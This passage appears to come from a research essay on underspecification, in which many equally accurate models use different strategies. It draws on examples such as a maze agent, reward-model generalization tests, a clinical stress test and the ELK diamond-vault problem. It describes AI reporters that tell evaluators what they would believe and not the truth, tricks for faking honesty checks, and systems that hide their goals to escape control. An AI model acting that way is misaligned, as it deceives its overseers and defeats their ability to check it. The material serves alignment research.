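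In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not determined whether the goal was color or shape, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behavior across seeds, so retraining with a different seed would not have revealed the ambiguity.

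### Broad data that leaves the ambiguity in place

Adding variety to the data helps only if the intended strategy and the proxy disagree on some of the new examples. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, showed this by fine-tuning language models as reward models on one kind of instruction and testing them on another, in 69 combinations. A 30-billion-parameter model trained to judge answers about Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about US history, although the subjects have little in common.

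This looks like evidence that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. But the models also tended to prefer responses with low perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns high probability. In both programming and history, the better answer is often also the more probable text, so generalizing from one subject to the other doesn't show which strategy a model learned.

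Clymer and colleagues therefore wrote examples that did. In a simplified version of one, the user asks for an animal that barks and tells the model not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn it $100. Reward models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions often failed on examples like this. On the 15 hardest combinations, methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning but still scored near or below chance on six.

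Clymer and colleagues also trained each model on up to 650 examples from the target task to estimate what it could do, and they judged generalization against that result, so the failures did not simply reflect a lack of ability. The models are now old, and current ones may generalize better, but a test on a new subject still can't distinguish between strategies that give the same answers on that subject.

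### Requirements, expert judgment and named concepts

Designers can also state how a model should behave instead of labeling more examples. D'Amour and colleagues describe such a statement as a contract precise enough for a stress test to show that a model breaks it.

One example is a network that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. The designers would want it to use the patient's physiology, but the records also show when each measurement was taken and which blood tests the staff ordered. A suitable requirement is that the predictions stay the same when all the times are shifted by a fixed amount and the tests with no direct bearing on kidney injury are removed. Performance fell under these changes and varied more between networks. The predictions of two networks that differed only in their seed changed by very different amounts. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained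 without the times was just as accurate on ordinary test data, so this part of the requirement could be met without losing accuracy.

A requirement like this covers many patients, and nobody has to know the right diagnosis for each. But each test covers only the change it makes. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal accuracy on ordinary test data often did well on one stress test and badly on another, so designers need a separate test for each property they care about.

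Requirements often come from experts. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) uses clinicians' expectations to constrain a model of prostate cancer risk and examines how the effect depends on the degree of underspecification. An expert might say that the risk should never fall as a certain measurement rises. In the five-feature example, requiring this of one feature would cut the billion candidates to about 19 million, and requiring it of all five would leave 7,579. Such a requirement applies to unseen inputs too, but it can exclude the right model if the expert is wrong.

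It is harder to write requirements for a model whose internal features have no names. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to solve this by building named concepts into a language model called Steerling-8B. They extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label text with them. The model has a layer just before its output that represents its internal state h as a sum. In simplified form,

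h = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + … + u

Each eₖ is the direction for one concept, cₖ is how strongly the concept is present, and u is everything that the named concepts do not capture. The model's score for a possible next token is the product of h with that token's weights w, so the score also splits exactly into parts:

h · w = c₁(e₁ · w) + c₂(e₂ · w) + … + u · w

Suppose the model is completing a loan decision, and the score for "denied" is 2.8. A concept for missed payments contributes 1.5, one for the applicant's neighborhood contributes 0.9, and the unnamed part contributes 0.4. Someone who thinks the neighborhood should not matter can remove that concept without retraining the model, lowering the score to 1.9.

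Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2–16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, Madsen and colleagues found that the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and that this reduction did not grow with scale over a thousandfold range of computing power.

The exact split covers only the last step. The rest of the network computes how strongly each concept is present, and it could use a proxy to do so. For example, the concept for missed payments might respond partly to the neighborhood, and removing the neighborhood concept would not remove that influence. Information can also reach the output through the unnamed part. Named concepts make requirements easier to state and test, but someone still has to decide which concepts should matter and check that each one means what its name suggests.

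### Answers that people cannot check

All of these approaches depend on someone recognizing the right behavior on at least some inputs where the strategies differ. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which nobody can recognize the right behavior on those inputs.

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions, and people choose the actions whose forecasts look good. Some actions are too complicated for people to follow, and one plan might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some way. They therefore want to train a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

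"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the room into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the video would believe.

| | Diamond safe | Theft that people can see | Hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator answers | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator answers | Yes | No | Yes |
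| Label that people can give | Yes | No | No reliable label |

The reporters disagree only in the last column, where people can't provide reliable labels. They have the same loss on every other input. This is like the five-feature example if people could label only patterns in which shape and color agree.

Human mistakes make the situation worse. If people mislabel 1% of the training examples because the video misled them, a perfect human simulator reproduces their mistakes and fits every label, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those examples. The direct translator then has a higher training loss, so the problem changes from underspecification to a structural conflict between fitting the labels and reporting honestly.

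Another approach, discussed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator's answers should vary less because they depend only on the actions and the video. But a reporter could also use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video, then answer as if that situation were real. Its answers would vary without being honest, and this strategy could be easier to learn than direct translation.

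Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a network of causes, some of which the developers can observe. In their example, an AI system reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine, so the developers cannot directly reward correct answers about sunshine. According to the theorem, no training method based only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. Training may instead produce a system that gives the answers its evaluators would judge to be true.

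The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, since their likelihood depends on inductive bias. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than behavior, or tools that let people observe more. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from the motion of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846.

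A model's internal activity could provide this extra information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models that can answer as either a truthful or an untruthful character, and examines whether researchers could still find the truthful character's knowledge inside the model while the untruthful one is answering. This would give them information the answers lack. But they would still need to know which internal signal represents the truth and which represents what people would believe, and the two may match on every example people can check.

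*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model on judgments labeled by quality. From these examples, the model can learn how answers change as evaluation improves. In use, it is instructed to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. However, the training examples don't include judgments of ideal quality, and a model could extrapolate the trend in more than one way.

Sometimes people could recognize the wrong behavior but can't safely test for it. In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, Carlsmith discusses AI systems that have a real opportunity to escape human control. Developers can't give a system that opportunity as a test, because a failure could be irreversible. They have to rely on its behavior in safe situations and on evidence about its internal processes. Carlsmith does not think this is hopeless, since people trust friends they have never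 tested this way, and researchers can run far more experiments on an AI system than on a person. But a system trying to hide its goals may behave well in those experiments.

### An opportunity or a hazard

Two groups of researchers draw nearly opposite lessons from large Rashomon sets. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, see them mainly as an opportunity. In their comparison on a set of credit records, seven kinds of model had test accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8% but used the data very differently. Scrambling one measure of how much credit a person was using raised the loss of a logistic regression by 23% but had no effect on a two-layer additive model that was about as accurate.

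A lender who objects to that measure can therefore avoid it without losing accuracy. Once TreeFARMS has listed the near-optimal decision trees, the lender can pick those that meet a requirement, such as equal error rates across groups. Rudin and colleagues point out that people often don't know what they want until they see a flaw, and with a full list they can switch to another model without starting again. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* adds that an organization can switch models when someone finds a way to attack the one in use. According to the same paper, however, each additional model the organization reveals gives an attacker more information about the training data.

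D'Amour and colleagues see this abundance of equally accurate models mainly as a hazard. Training that selects only for accuracy returns an arbitrary one of them, which may fail after deployment even though a better one was available. Averaging many models does not solve the problem. They compare it to averaging contradictory causal explanations, which rarely gives the right one, and report that the average can do worse than the best single model where stress-test results vary a lot. Langosco and colleagues raise a similar concern about goals, and Christiano and colleagues raise one about honesty.

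The two groups disagree less about the facts than this suggests. D'Amour and colleagues also think that designers can often add requirements without losing accuracy, and Rudin and colleagues also criticize training one model and trusting its test score. Their disagreement comes mostly from which properties they have in mind and whether anyone can check them.

| Wanted property | How people could check it |
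|---|---|
| A small tree never lowers a risk score for an extra offense | Read every branch |
| A kidney model ignores the time of day | Shift the times and compare predictions |
| A game agent goes for the coin | Move the coin |
| A reporter is honest about hidden tampering | No reliable labels |
| A system turns down a real chance to escape control | The test itself could be catastrophic |

Rudin and colleagues work mostly with the first kind of property, in small models for noisy tabular data. There, a large set of equally accurate models gives people more to choose from, and they can confirm that they chose well. For properties at the bottom of the table, a large set may also contain a model with the wanted property, but nobody can identify it from its behavior, so having more candidates doesn't help.

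The properties in between can be checked only if someone thinks of the right test. Alavi's certificate for edited images, for example, covers only the kinds of edit that the designer tried. A large Rashomon set can make it easier to find a model with the properties the designers listed, but it can also make it easier to choose one that lacks the properties they left out.
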